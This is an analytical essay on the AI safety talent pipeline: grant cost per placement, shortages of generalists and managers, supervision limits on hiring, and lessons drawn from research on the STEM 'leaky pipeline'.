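If Kairos placed another 80 people over the next two years, the grant would cost $625,000 per person. Kairos would have to place 500 to bring that down to $100,000. This measure is unfair to Kairos in some ways, because the grant also pays for things such as the Talent Commons directory and support for students who may enter the field later. But these wider aims make it hard to say what result would show that the grant was a mistake.

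Past results are also a poor guide because Kairos has changed its strategy. In January 2026 it had three staff and had concentrated on programmes that cost little for each additional person, such as SPAR, which is remote and typically takes participants 5–20 hours a week for three months. In February it decided to expand the team and try a wider range of projects, citing a shortage of generalists, more confidence in its abilities and easier access to money. It took over the Global Challenges Project, a series of workshops, and started the Generator Residency. It now has 12 staff and plans to have 18 by the end of the year, then start an incubator for new organisations in 2027.

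The 80 placements came mostly from the cheaper programmes, so they are weak evidence of what a residency or an incubator will achieve. Kairos considers short workshops the best method it knows for moving people who have already heard of AI safety into full-time work, but gives no placement rate for them. One reader of the announcement worried that Kairos was taking on too many new directions at once and overestimating how clearly it could define success in each.

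Applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. Kairos says many applicants cited recent AI news as the reason they were interested, and that strong applications rose more slowly than the total. A funder should therefore not treat the increase as a result of its grants.

### What a count of transitions rewards

A programme judged by placements does best if its participants take jobs that are easy to trace and that the funder recognises. Kairos, for instance, counts only placements at organisations it considers committed to AI safety. Such employers often have many good applicants, so a participant who gets a job there may displace someone else who would have done it well. Someone who becomes the only person thinking about AI risk in a ministry or an insurance company may displace nobody, but a search of well-known safety organisations will miss them.

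Counting whole careers also favours the young, because a student with 45 years of work ahead offers three times as many years as a professional with 15. The result can reverse if work done sooner is worth more than work done later. With the Center for AI Safety's discount of 20% a year, the professional's 15 years, starting now, are worth about 4.8 years of work today. The student's 45 years are worth about two if they begin in four years, or 4.4 if they begin in seven months.

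The case for funding students depends heavily on how soon they start. Kairos once considered moving much of its effort away from early-career people because it thought they would take too long to become useful. It now expects them to take less time, which is one of its reasons for expanding support for student groups.

A simple count also subtracts nothing for participants who go on to make AI more capable. Only 1.4% of respondents to MATS's 2024 survey were doing so. In the discussion of Bergal's article, someone from MATS cited data that followed careers over time and gave a ratio of eight alumni in safety jobs to one in a capabilities job, which would put 11% of the two groups combined in capabilities. The same person thought that one additional safety researcher might offset ten to 100 additional capabilities researchers, in which case MATS would still do far more good than harm.

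A critic of Kairos doubted that safety workers always offset capabilities workers. Suppose AI companies need one safety researcher for every nine capabilities researchers, and only safety researchers are hard to find. A programme that trains more safety researchers could then help the companies move faster. Whether a placement at an AI company helps or harms would then depend on what is holding that company back.

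Some of Bergal's readers traced the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to earlier efforts to build the field, and thought the harm from those companies might outweigh all the good those efforts did. Bergal replied that anyone who counts the companies as a result of those efforts must also count the movement concerned about catastrophic risk. Bergal thinks the world would be less prepared for the risks without that movement. Counting jobs can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how much the jobs are worth.

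### Acting with little time

Funders who expect powerful AI within a few years have a reason to accept weak evidence. A study that followed this winter's applicants for eighteen months after the admission decisions would report in the second half of 2028, and one of Bergal's readers expects AI to outperform top human experts by that year. Staff time is also scarce. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, so a week spent on evaluation could delay about $600,000 in grants.

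Another commenter on Bergal's article expected AI safety to receive far more money soon, partly from donors connected with Anthropic. The field would then need people and projects to spend it on, and programmes that supply them take time to build. On this view, funders should support these programmes before they can prove that the programmes work.

Short timelines also count against some of the same programmes. The reader who mentioned 2028 guessed that half of the people who start studying or working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. That reader would already give less priority to the early stages of the funnel, but conceded that this applies much less to policy and communications. Bergal accepted that short timelines weaken the case for working with high school students, but had seen many people, including some university students, start useful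 work in less than a year.

Funders can keep making grants while they collect better evidence, and they don't have to wait until 2028, because the study Thomas-Walters proposes can use admission decisions made years ago. Setting aside 1% of Kairos's grant would provide $500,000 for it, more than 100 times the cash cost of the Australian conference study.

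## Does the pipeline supply the people that employers lack?

A programme can find jobs for most of its participants without training the people whom employers find hardest to hire. Chris Clay argued in 2025 that this had happened across AI safety. By Clay's count, only three of the field's more than 20 full-time fellowships were for people who did not want to do research. Yet most of the leaders Clay spoke to thought the field needed managers, policy staff and communicators more than it needed researchers. Clay had run into the problem personally, spending six months applying to other fellowships without success after finishing a selective one for people not yet at university.

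### How research fellowships shape the rest of the field

According to Clay, the problem starts with research fellowships, which admit so few applicants that nearly everyone who gets in is both very good at research and keen to make a career of it. These people are the most likely to stay in AI safety, so they also end up in many of its management, policy and advocacy jobs, where they are probably using their second-best skills. Clay thought that someone at the 94th percentile for research, who would narrowly miss a fellowship, could easily be at the 99th for advocacy or government work.

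Such a filter could remove most of the best managers. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the fellowships take the 50 best researchers. If management skill were unrelated to research skill, the fellowships would on average reject nine or ten of the ten best managers. Even if the two skills had a correlation of 0.5, they would reject six or seven. The field loses these people only if they have no other way to enter it.

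Clay also thought the fellowships give newcomers the wrong idea of what the field needs. Thousands apply for them every year, while very few write to organisations offering to do other kinds of work. But most student organisers still aim to become researchers, and they have other reasons to prefer research. Żurek points out in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that they usually study computer science and that technical jobs tend to pay better.

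For the last step in the argument, which concerns hiring, Clay imagined two applicants for a senior management job. One went through MATS, became a safety researcher and was promoted to research manager. The other took an MBA, managed people at a technology company and discovered AI safety in mid-career. Clay expected many employers to consider the first applicant more committed to the cause, even if the second had started an AI safety group in their spare time.

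Clay spent only about 30 hours on the subject and rated the argument's reliability as medium at best. The main survey behind the argument covered 25 leaders in effective altruism as a whole. One reader objected that the field already puts a lot of effort into training policy staff.

### Can researchers learn to manage?

The same reader, who had done a lot of hiring, would choose the applicant from MATS. They had trained people like this applicant to be adequate managers, but didn't think they could teach the other applicant enough about the technical work to set good priorities. A mathematician who had worked in the civil service agreed. The mathematician had once taught mathematics to non-technical people at an effective altruism organisation, and all of the students dropped out.

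This is a good reason to promote researchers into jobs that involve choosing between research projects. It is a weaker reason to promote them into jobs that involve running an office, managing a budget or talking to journalists. Żurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) gives some idea of how common each kind of job is. Żurek analysed three years of advertisements from the 80,000 Hours job board, which labels each one with the main skills required, and looked separately at 349 leadership posts.

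| Skill | Share of all postings | Share of leadership postings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Research | 43% | 9% |
| Policy | 24% | 34% |
| Software engineering | 21% | 3% |
| Operations | 19% | 36% |
| Information security | 19% | 6% |
| Management | 14% | 52% |

Research is the most common requirement overall but is rare for leadership roles. This supports Clay's view, though less strongly than the table suggests, because the board labels only the most important skills. A director may still need to understand research well enough to judge it, which was the point of the reply.

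The reply also depends on someone teaching the researchers to manage. Joe Hajj, one of the Generator residents, interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, new managers typically get no training and learn by trial and error or from whatever advice they can find. Hajj has been piloting workshops for them.

The reader who preferred the MATS applicant thought Clay was mostly wrong about commitment. They set a low bar for it and had hired at least four people who looked less committed to effective altruism than either of Clay's applicants. But they admitted that employers know what doing well at MATS means, and that they might have missed two or three of those four hires if whoever read the applications had not recognised what made them stand out. Former fellows can therefore have an advantage even when an employer doesn't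 care much about commitment.

### What is scarce, role by role

Employers broadly agree with Clay about research. The 38 leaders in 80,000 Hours' 2025 survey found it hardest to hire potential chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI safety.

According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, fellowships bring plenty of juniors into technical research, but the field has too few senior researchers to supervise them. Research managers are especially scarce, although they need not be outstanding researchers themselves. The paper also reports that AI security has very few training programmes of its own, even though it is in high demand. In Żurek's other study, 49% of the 645 postings from AI companies called for information security skills.

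Żurek found 15 to 20 policy fellowships and guesses that they train several hundred people a year. Some policy jobs require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, and many require living in Washington or Brussels. Experience is harder to supply. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025, and heard that many technically strong candidates do not know how government works. They may not know which agencies exist or how a rule gets made, and the interviewees thought people learn much of this only by working in government.

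Grantmakers are the smallest group. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that there are 30 to 60 worldwide. One grantmaker told Żurek that foundations often hire young people because experienced people are too valuable in their current jobs. Foundations may also be unable to grow much faster than they do now. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Żurek guesses that faster growth could lower the quality of the work, though not based on anything the foundations have said.

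Żurek could not establish whether the field lacks leaders and founders. A few organisations have struggled for a long time to find a leader, but a researcher may step in out of duty, which hides the vacancy. No incubator has published evidence that it is short of good founders.

Żurek also found almost no current public information about hiring needs at policy organisations, and too little about those at foundations other than Coefficient Giving. The review draws heavily on what staff at MATS and Coefficient Giving have written, and Żurek had been in the field for only four months. Readers challenged the claim that almost nobody outside AI safety has experience of field-building. One pointed to the environmental movement, where the Sierra Club alone has about four million members and chapters across the United States. Żurek replied that people with this experience exist but have no common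 job title or meeting place that would help employers find them.

### The shortage of generalists

In *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (April 2026), Topaz, agucova and Bates went further than Clay and called generalists the main constraint on the field's growth. They counted about seven programmes for people who do not want to be researchers and expected these to train around 300 people in 2026. That number includes journalists, startup founders, policy fellows and the student organisers in Pathfinder, so it overstates the supply of managers and operations staff. They estimated that Pathfinder and the few field-building places at Astra, a fellowship run by Constellation, lead to only five to ten generalist hires a year.

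In Żurek's data, the 80,000 Hours board carried about 520 postings a year that asked for research skills and 690 that did not. At that rate, Żurek's estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows in 2026 would mean four or five fellows for every research posting, while there would be fewer than one non-research fellow for every two other postings. The comparison is rough because the board misses many jobs, some people do several fellowships, and the 690 include engineering and security jobs that would suit few of the 300 non-research fellows. Research fellows can also apply for the non-research postings. Still, the first ratio is about ten times the second, and only very large errors would close that gap.

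Topaz and colleagues had an interest in the result, because the same article announced the Generator Residency and invited people to apply. About 1,500 people applied, and 27 took part. They spent the summer on projects with advice from experienced generalists, and some worked directly for organisations. One of them, Matt Handzel, became chief of staff to the founder of a new organisation and mostly worked on recruiting. The organisers hope that most residents who want jobs will have full-time ones within a year of the programme ending, so the outcome will not be known until August 2027.

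MATS has also started a track for founders and field-builders, according to Kairos. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) offers a fellowship for projects other than traditional research, described in *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*. Not all of these places are additional. Astra had only two field-building fellows in the first half of 2026, and it dropped its field-building track for the next round because the residency was replacing it.

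Most of these programmes train people early in their careers, while the worst shortage seems to be of senior staff. But 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well career review* reports that many organisations now fill some senior posts by promoting juniors, because they can't find experienced people who understand their thinking. One expert would accept several years' less management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on questions of strategy.

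Junior grantmakers have also done well. In a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a team leader at Coefficient Giving named four people who were hired during or soon after their studies and who, within 18 months, had directed large sums and helped set strategy. These were presumably exceptional hires.

### How a job can attract hundreds of applicants and stay empty

Topaz and colleagues report that a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. A non-research post may get hundreds of applications, but often only zero to five come from people who are capable, committed to the mission and well informed about AI safety. The employers are unnamed, so outsiders can't check these figures.

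A post can easily run out of candidates when it has several requirements. Suppose 300 people apply to run a fellowship. One in five has managed a team, one in ten knows the field well, and one in five has the judgement the employer wants. If these qualities are unrelated, about one applicant has all three:

300 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.2

In practice, the first two probably exclude each other to some extent, because people who have spent years managing teams have had less time for AI safety courses and conferences. Żurek says employers usually choose between committed juniors and uncommitted seniors. If only one in 50 of the experienced applicants knew the field, the employer would find a suitable person in roughly one of every four hiring rounds.

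A large number of applicants therefore doesn't show that whoever gets the job has displaced someone equally good.

The number of suitable people also depends on how strict the employer is, and knowledge of AI safety is the most disputed requirement. Topaz and colleagues think specialists in finance or law can manage without it, but programme managers cannot. A reader who does similar work at a think tank covering dozens of subjects thought a good manager could learn enough in two or three weeks. One of the authors replied that programme managers at small organisations make strategic decisions every week, and that newcomers can take months to learn to make them well, if they ever do. This author had also seen a few organisations hire outsiders successfully. A comparison of how outsiders and insiders perform after a year in the same kind of job could help settle the matter, but nobody has published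 one.

Employers overlook some suitable applicants. Researchers can show their papers, but a manager's judgement is hard to assess from outside, so employers rely on referrals and on people they have met. The experienced applicants interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* described entering the field as the most complicated career change they had made. Other suitable people never apply. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* notes that AI safety organisations mostly have fewer than 50 staff and cannot match the pay of large technology companies.

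Employers may also prefer to leave a job unfilled rather than hire someone they have doubts about. Several of Clay's readers discussed placing trainees in operations jobs, and one suspected that organisations resist this because bad operations work can do real damage, while a weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time.

### Trained people or jobs?

More fellowships should increase the number of people working in the field if it lacks trained people, but will mostly increase the number waiting for jobs if it lacks organisations able to employ them. Teichman's interviews suggest that a shortage of supervision limits how many junior researchers can be hired. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision, and they trust a recommendation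 from a colleague who has worked with the candidate more than publications or job interviews.

The number of juniors hired is then the smallest of three numbers:

junior hires = min(suitable candidates, funded posts, places under supervisors)

Suppose 100 suitable people want jobs, employers have money for 60, and ten senior researchers each have time for two more juniors. Employers hire 20. Neither training another 100 people nor adding money for salaries would change the number hired. Five more senior researchers with time for four juniors each would double that number.

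Grantmaking has a similar limit. The team leader at Coefficient Giving said that it can take on only so many early-career people before it needs more experienced managers. Teichman also found that some larger organisations had the capacity to grow but were held back by internal limits on headcount rather than a shortage of candidates or supervisors.

The hiring records that Thomas-Walters suggests collecting could also show which limit applies. If posts stay open for a long time and have few good finalists, that would suggest a shortage of trained people. Posts that fill quickly from several good finalists would suggest a shortage of jobs. If supervision is the limit, employers should have money left for junior posts and should hire several juniors soon after a senior researcher arrives. Old staff lists should make it fairly easy to check for such hiring after a senior researcher's arrival.

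The current evidence comes mostly from employers' own accounts, which differ. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), which reports 31 earlier interviews by MATS, found that teams of fewer than 10 people mainly wanted researchers to run experiments, while teams of 10 to 30 also prioritised managers and communicators. One small research organisation had recently solved its operations problem through a single referral.

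The two shortages can also worsen each other. Żurek argues that a good head of operations may allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. After founding Apollo Research, Marius Hobbhahn argued that existing organisations were growing too slowly to use all the available talent, and that the field needed more organisations. New organisations need founders and operations staff. A trained researcher may therefore lack a job partly because the field has trained too few people to run organisations that would hire researchers. In that case, moving some training money from research to management could eventually create more research jobs.

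### Are AI systems reducing the demand for junior researchers?

Many of the organisations Teichman spoke to expect to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. They find that senior engineers get more out of AI tools because they notice when AI-written code is badly designed. Junior engineers more often accept such code, and someone then has to rewrite it. Most of the technical organisations also expect people who can create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments.

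These are forecasts. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report's predictions had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally checked.

Current vacancies show that junior jobs are scarce, but they don't show why. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined 69 posts open at eight organisations on one day in June. Only 6%, or about four posts, were clearly open to people with two years' experience or less, while 46% had senior titles. Most of the others gave no clear sign of level, so some may also have been open to beginners. Anthropic's vacancies, most of which are not in safety, had a similar share of early-career posts.

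Entry-level jobs were already rare before the latest AI systems. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) found few of them in 2023 and 2024, when the average number of AI jobs the organisation posted rose from 63 to 105 a month. Most of that growth was in jobs for people with one to nine years' experience. The two sources define junior jobs differently, so comparing them can't show whether the share of junior jobs has fallen.

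The number of places for trainees is still growing. Anthropic has taken more than 200 people into its fellowship since early 2025 and has widened the range of research it covers. But a fellowship is temporary, and a company can expand one while hiring fewer junior staff. MATS offers a residency of 6 to 24 months for researchers pursuing ambitious projects of their own. That would give employers more time to see who can work independently, which some of Teichman's interviewees said a three-month fellowship is too short to show.

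The data for a better answer probably exist. 80,000 Hours sorted its postings by experience in 2025, and Żurek has used three years of its postings, up to March 2026. Someone could count junior and senior posts each month at the same organisations, and compare research with operations. If AI is replacing junior researchers, junior research posts should have fallen relative to senior ones. They should also have fallen more than junior posts in work that AI does less well. A fall across all junior posts would point instead to a shortage of managers or money.

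## What did research on the leaky pipeline in science and engineering find?

Researchers in the United States have argued for about forty years over whether a "leaky pipeline" from school to a career explains who enters science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Miller (2018), in *Characterizing Pathways for Joining STEM in College and Beyond*, credits Sue Berryman's 1983 report *Who Will Do Science?* with popularizing the image. Wu and Uttal (2020), in *Beyond the Leaky Pipeline*, cite a 1986 National Research Council report as a source for the leaks.

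### The forecast of 675,000 missing scientists

The pipeline became a national policy issue through the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research. In 1984 the White House asked NSF's policy analysts to compare the future supply of scientists and engineers with demand. In *NSF Review*, Wells (1992) described what followed to Congress on behalf of its auditors, the General Accounting Office. In April 1987 NSF sent a paper called *The Science and Engineering Pipeline* to more than 2,000 people. It projected a shortfall of 692,000 bachelor's degrees between 1985 and 2010. A slightly different figure, 675,000, became famous.

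Mervis (1991), in *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage*, sets out how Peter House, the head of the NSF division responsible, arrived at that number. The college-age population had peaked in the early 1980s and would shrink for most of the 1990s. House assumed that a steady 4–5% of young people would take degrees in science or engineering. For demand, House used the number of graduates in 1984–86, which was a record. The shortfall for any later year was then:

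shortfall = yearly degrees in 1984–86 − (share taking science degrees × number of young people)

Adding up twenty years of this gives 675,000, or about 34,000 a year. But the first term measures past supply, and the formula doesn't include employers' demand. If the share stays fixed and the number of young people falls, the formula produces a shortage even when nobody is hiring. Labour economists also doubted that anyone could forecast supply separately from demand, since students respond to job prospects.

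The number spread anyway. A 1990 law on science education cited it to justify more federal spending, and House and a colleague wrote in a book that it had helped justify President Reagan's proposal to double NSF's budget. Allan Bromley, a presidential science adviser, worried that students would crowd into whichever fields the forecasts favoured and create new imbalances.

By April 1992, the predicted shortage should have been under way for several years. *Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed* (West, 1992) reports that experts told a congressional hearing the shortage had "never materialized" and that many fields had too many trained workers. House replied that the study described a hypothetical situation and was never meant to forecast actual supply and demand. NSF's director conceded that others had used it "well beyond its limited utility". NSF had also given Congress a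 list of nine people who had supposedly reviewed the study. When Wells's colleagues contacted them, eight said they had given no formal comments and the ninth could not remember.

The forecast failed because its estimate of demand was wrong, so its failure is weak evidence about whether the pipeline describes careers correctly. It does show how easily people can mistake a smaller flow of graduates for a shortage.

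### Why were women and minorities missing?

The pipeline model outlasted the forecast partly because it also seemed to explain why some groups were underrepresented in science. Berryman argued that women and some racial minorities were scarce among people with science PhDs because they left at higher rates at several points after high school. A House task force also linked the two issues by asking the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, to study both the future supply of scientists and the barriers facing women and minorities.

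Joe Alper's influential 1993 article in *Science* was titled "The Pipeline is Leaking Women All the Way Along". Elaine Seymour and Nancy Hewitt's 1997 book *Talking About Leaving* drew on long interviews with 335 students at seven institutions. According to Science in the Classroom's *Studies suggest a two-way street for science majors* (2014), the book made students' reasons for leaving a popular research topic. By the early 2000s the pipeline was the standard framework for studying scientific careers, according to two sociologists who criticised it.

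Researchers can test Berryman's explanation at each step. In *The bachelor's to Ph.D. STEM pipeline no longer leaks more women than men*, Miller and Wai (2015) tested the step from a bachelor's degree to a PhD. They used two national surveys from 2010, one of about 77,000 college graduates and one of about 31,000 people with doctorates, and compared people who had graduated in the same years. The table, calculated from their estimates, gives the share of graduates in physical science, engineering, mathematics and computing who later earned a PhD in those fields.

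| Bachelor's degree earned | Women | Men | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1971–75 | 3.2% | 5.1% | 0.63 |
| 1976–80 | 3.4% | 5.6% | 0.60 |
| 1981–85 | 3.5% | 5.3% | 0.66 |
| 1986–90 | 2.7% | 4.1% | 0.65 |
| 1991–95 | 3.4% | 3.5% | 0.97 |
| 1996–2000 | 2.8% | 3.0% | 0.95 |

Berryman was right about this step at the time. Women who graduated in the 1970s and 1980s were about two thirds as likely as men to go on to a PhD, but the difference had nearly vanished for graduates of the 1990s. The rates for the 1990s graduates are somewhat too low, because some of them would finish a PhD after 2010. Miller and Wai also compared the groups the same number of years after graduation and found the same pattern.

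The table also shows that the gap closed mostly because men's rate fell, while women's rate was much the same in the early 1990s as in the late 1970s. Men's rate fell in mathematics and computing, women's rose in physical science, and in engineering both happened to some extent. Someone who wanted equal chances for women would call this progress, even though the leak would seem worse to someone worried about a shortage of scientists.

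Once the gap at this step had closed, stopping leaks could do little more to raise women's share of these fields. Women earned 25% of the bachelor's degrees in them, and Miller and Wai report that the figure would have been only 27% if women and men had stayed in their majors at equal rates during college. Women's share was low mostly because few women started in these majors. After the PhD, women were still more likely than men to leave academic life science, but not physics or engineering, the male-dominated fields that people first used the pipeline metaphor to describe.

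Miller and Wai also thought the metaphor could hurt the people it described. They quoted a woman who wrote on Twitter that anyone who talks about the leaky pipeline is calling her a "drip".

### Scientists who lacked the early signs

Miller and Wai followed people forward from one degree to the next. In *Problematizing the STEM Pipeline Metaphor* (2014), Cannady, Greenwald and Harris started with people who had become scientists or engineers and checked whether they had passed the expected points on the way. They used a national survey that began with eighth-graders, who are about 13, in 1988, and concluded that nearly half of those who became scientists or engineers had not followed the route the pipeline implies.

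Larger figures from the same paper also circulate, but they conflict as commonly described. One claim is that 72.7% of those who reached STEM careers had neither taken calculus in high school nor shown an early interest in the field. But an essay in Inside Higher Ed says the paper found that 39% had both the interest and the coursework, so at most 61% could have lacked both. Miller and Wai cite a different 39%, the share of STEM graduates who had not intended to enter these fields when asked in 8th or 12th grade. "Nearly half" is the safest figure to repeat because it comes from the paper's own abstract.

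Later data show a similar pattern. Miller reports that 49% of STEM graduates who started college in 2003 had not taken calculus in high school. The share was 64% in computer science and 30% in mathematics, so the pipeline model fits some fields much better than others.

*Pathways to a STEMM Profession* (the second M is for medicine) found that taking calculus in high school was one of the strongest predictors of working in these fields as a young adult. Calculus can be a strong predictor even if many scientists never took it. Suppose 40 of the 200 students who take calculus become scientists, and 40 of the 800 who don't take it also become scientists. Half of the scientists lacked calculus, yet students who took it were four times as likely to become scientists (20% against 5%). In this example, a school could reasonably encourage calculus, but a university that required it would turn away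 half of its future scientists.

Some evidence also supports the pipeline model. *Pipeline Persistence* found that most students who concentrate in STEM choose it during high school, and that the choice is linked more to growing interest than to grades.

### Late entrants

Salzman, Douglas and Khudododov (2025) tested the pipeline model's assumption that people enter only at the start, so their number can only fall. In *Reconceptualizing STEM college pathways*, they used surveys of students who entered four-year colleges in 2004 and 2012. They found that about a third of the students who intended to study STEM graduated in something else. But in both groups, more students graduated in STEM than had started in it, because others had joined along the way. The study has since appeared in a journal as *Reconceptualizing college STEM pathways* (2026).

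The paper reports that just under 20% of STEM graduates began with a non-STEM major, which is too few to account for all the late entrants. Suppose 300 students start in STEM and 100 of them switch out. For 300 to graduate in STEM, another 100 must join, so at least a third of the graduates must be late entrants. The other late entrants had not declared a major when they started, and in the 2004 group they outnumbered those who had switched from another subject.

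Some undeclared students surely meant to study science all along, perhaps at colleges that don't let freshmen declare a major. Counting them as starters makes the pipeline look leakier. In the 2004 group, graduates outnumbered starters by 8.1%. The researchers checked this by moving some undeclared students into the starting group, and their results ranged from a 0.3% loss to that 8.1% gain. It is therefore safer to say that the 2004 group had about as many graduates as starters than to say it had more.

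A bigger limitation is that the study includes only people who finished a bachelor's degree within six years, as the Heldrich Center's *New Research Finds College STEM Pathways Are a Two-Way Street* (2026) notes. Students who left college altogether are in neither count. *STEM Attrition* (Chen, 2013), a report for the US Department of Education, included them. It found that 48% of bachelor's students who entered STEM had left STEM by 2009, about half by changing major and the rest by leaving college.

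The two results are fairly consistent. Of 100 students who enter STEM, about 24 change major, 24 leave college and 52 stay in STEM. Among the 76 who stay in college, 24, or about a third, leave STEM. If STEM graduates outnumber those 76 by 8%, there are about 82 graduates for every 100 original entrants. This calculation is rough because the two studies define entrants slightly differently, but it suggests that late entrants replace most, though perhaps not all, of the students who leave.

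Excluding students who quit college also hides differences between groups. *Does STEM Stand Out* points out that Black and Latino students are less likely than white students to complete college, and argues that researchers should count quitting college as a form of leaving STEM.

Changing subject is also common outside STEM. *Women and Men of the Engineering Path*, a monograph on college students' routes through engineering, found that only 42% of graduates who had started with a field in mind took their degree in it. Miller cites data in which STEM majors lost students at a rate similar to or lower than that of other majors. Salzman told Science in the Classroom in 2014 that researchers had defined attrition as the problem, which had "led researchers down a certain path".

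In Miller's data, the late entrants had weaker high school preparation than students who had been in STEM from the start, and about the same as those who left. But their grades in STEM courses were similar to those of the students who had been there throughout, and they were as likely to graduate within four years.

People also enter STEM after college. In 2015, about 1.2 million STEM workers, a fifth of those with degrees, had degrees only in non-STEM fields. Computing was far more open to them than engineering.

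### What counts as leaving?

These findings depend on how researchers define STEM work. *Beyond the “STEM Pipeline”* (Skrentny and Lewis, 2021) applied two definitions to the same people, using national surveys of college graduates from 2003 to 2015. Judged by job title, about 40% of employed STEM graduates worked in STEM, but more than 70% said their job required the technical knowledge of a STEM degree.

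Roughly a third of the graduates had a job that did not count as STEM by title but used STEM knowledge. Many were doctors, managers or science teachers. About a quarter had left STEM by both definitions. The second measure may not be better, because it relies on people's own judgement of whether their job uses STEM knowledge, and some doctors answered yes while others answered no. Still, the choice of measure changes the share counted as leaving by 30 percentage points, and a better programme for students could not easily change it that much.

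The differences between groups depended less on the definition. In 2015, 46% of male STEM graduates and 28% of female STEM graduates worked in STEM when jobs were classified by title. When jobs were classified by the knowledge they used, the figures were 78% and 61%. Black graduates were also less likely than white graduates to stay in STEM by either measure. A different definition can therefore remove most of the measured leak without removing the inequality that first drew attention to it.

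Skrentny and Lewis questioned whether leaving STEM is a failure. People with STEM degrees who worked in other fields seemed well prepared for their jobs but were less satisfied with them. This counts against treating them as wasted talent and against assuming that everyone who leaves finds something better.

### Pathways and braided rivers

Most critics want to replace the pipeline model with "pathways", a network of routes that people can join, leave and rejoin. The idea is now common in official reports. The National Academies' *Transforming Undergraduate STEM Education* (2025), for example, describes students' varied routes and notes that fewer than half of undergraduates are first-time, full-time students straight from high school.

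Rebecca Batchelor and five other geoscientists proposed a more elaborate version, the braided river, in Eos (2021), a magazine for earth and space scientists. A braided river has many shallow channels that split, rejoin and shift over time. Similarly, people might come to science from other professions, change pace or direction, and return after a break. The article recommends short courses for people changing careers, realistic part-time jobs, research money for scientists returning mid-career, and mentors for people of all ages.

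The braided river paper presents no data, and it is hard to think of any that would contradict its model, which fits both people who enter at 18 and never leave and people who enter at 45 and leave twice. Alemán-Díaz and Etson (2025) support the model with case studies and acknowledge that the pipeline has had "some utility". Case studies can show that a programme built on the model is workable, but a programme built on the pipeline might have done as well. The recommendations are easier to test than the metaphor. For example, if funding helps scientists return, those who receive it should return at a higher rate than similar people who don't.

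Researchers can make predictions from pathways by attaching numbers to them, as in the Markov models of staffing. Miller estimated the effect of women staying in STEM majors at the same rate as men, and the effect of women joining from other majors at the same rate as men. Equal rates of joining would add more women than equal rates of staying. A pipeline model cannot be used for this comparison because it has no rate for joining.

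Miller also found that low grades in introductory STEM courses strongly predicted leaving, while high grades hardly predicted joining. Taking STEM courses early in college did predict joining, but students who take them may already have been thinking of switching. A university could test whether the courses cause people to join by offering places at random to students in other subjects.

Measuring pathways directly is difficult. MacPherson, Chaffee and colleagues (2024), in *Pipeline Schmipeline*, surveyed 865 people who had worked alongside scientists as high school students in a large north-eastern city. They asked about belonging, discrimination and well-being as well as career plans. Of the 358 who answered, 72% were studying or working in STEM or health, a category the researchers had widened to include nursing and science teaching. Because 59% of the group did not reply, the share of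 all 865 could be from 30% to 88%.

MacPherson and colleagues suggest judging programmes partly by whether people flourish, which they measured with eight statements such as "I lead a purposeful and meaningful life". This would stop a programme from counting someone as a success for staying in a job that makes them miserable. But a programme could score well by attracting people who were already happy, so it would need a comparison group just as much as if it counted jobs.

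Skrentny and Lewis doubt that replacing "pipeline" with "pathways" changes much. They think most research on pathways still treats moving forward as normal and leaving as a problem.

### The case for keeping the stages

A model with stages can show where two groups begin to differ, even if many people skip some of the stages. *Pathways of Opportunity in STEM* followed students at one large research university. Women were less likely than men to graduate in STEM because fewer of them arrived intending to. Gaps by race and by parents' education had more to do with high school preparation and first-year grades. To narrow all these gaps, a university would need to recruit women from other subjects and give other students more help with their early courses. Each group's overall graduation rate would not have shown that the gaps had different causes.

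Studying a single stage can also show how people respond to the same setback. Sanabria and Penner used college transcripts to study students who failed introductory calculus, a course that often weeds people out. Women who failed it were substantially less likely to earn a STEM degree. If men who fail are more likely to retake the course, a university could narrow the gender gap by encouraging women to retake it too, without making the course easier.

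Miller and Wai reject the pipeline metaphor, but their study supports measuring each stage separately. Doing so allowed them to show that the gap between men's and women's rates of going on to a PhD had largely closed. They also accept that the pipeline may describe academic careers after the PhD quite well. A student can still switch to physics early in college, but someone with a humanities doctorate has almost no chance of becoming a physics professor.

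The pipeline model is therefore most useful for studying stages that people must pass through, and for comparing groups at those stages. It predicts poorly how many scientists a country will have, because it leaves out everyone who enters science by another route.

### What might carry over to AI safety

None of these researchers studied AI safety, so what follows is inference.

Late entrants should affect the size of any field in the same way. If 80 of 100 people who take an introductory course go elsewhere, the field can still grow if enough people arrive without taking it. Organisers who follow only their own participants therefore can't tell whether the field is growing, shrinking or staying the same size. The calculus example should also apply to AI safety. A fellowship may be right that applicants who have done an AI safety course are more likely to enter the field, but it could still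 miss many good people by requiring one.

NSF's mistake is also easy to repeat in AI safety. Anyone who assumes the field needs as many new researchers as it gained last year will see a shortage whenever fewer people apply. Unfilled jobs are better evidence of a shortage. It also helps to know who benefits from a forecast, since NSF was asking for a larger budget and some recent warnings about a lack of generalists came from people launching a programme to train them.

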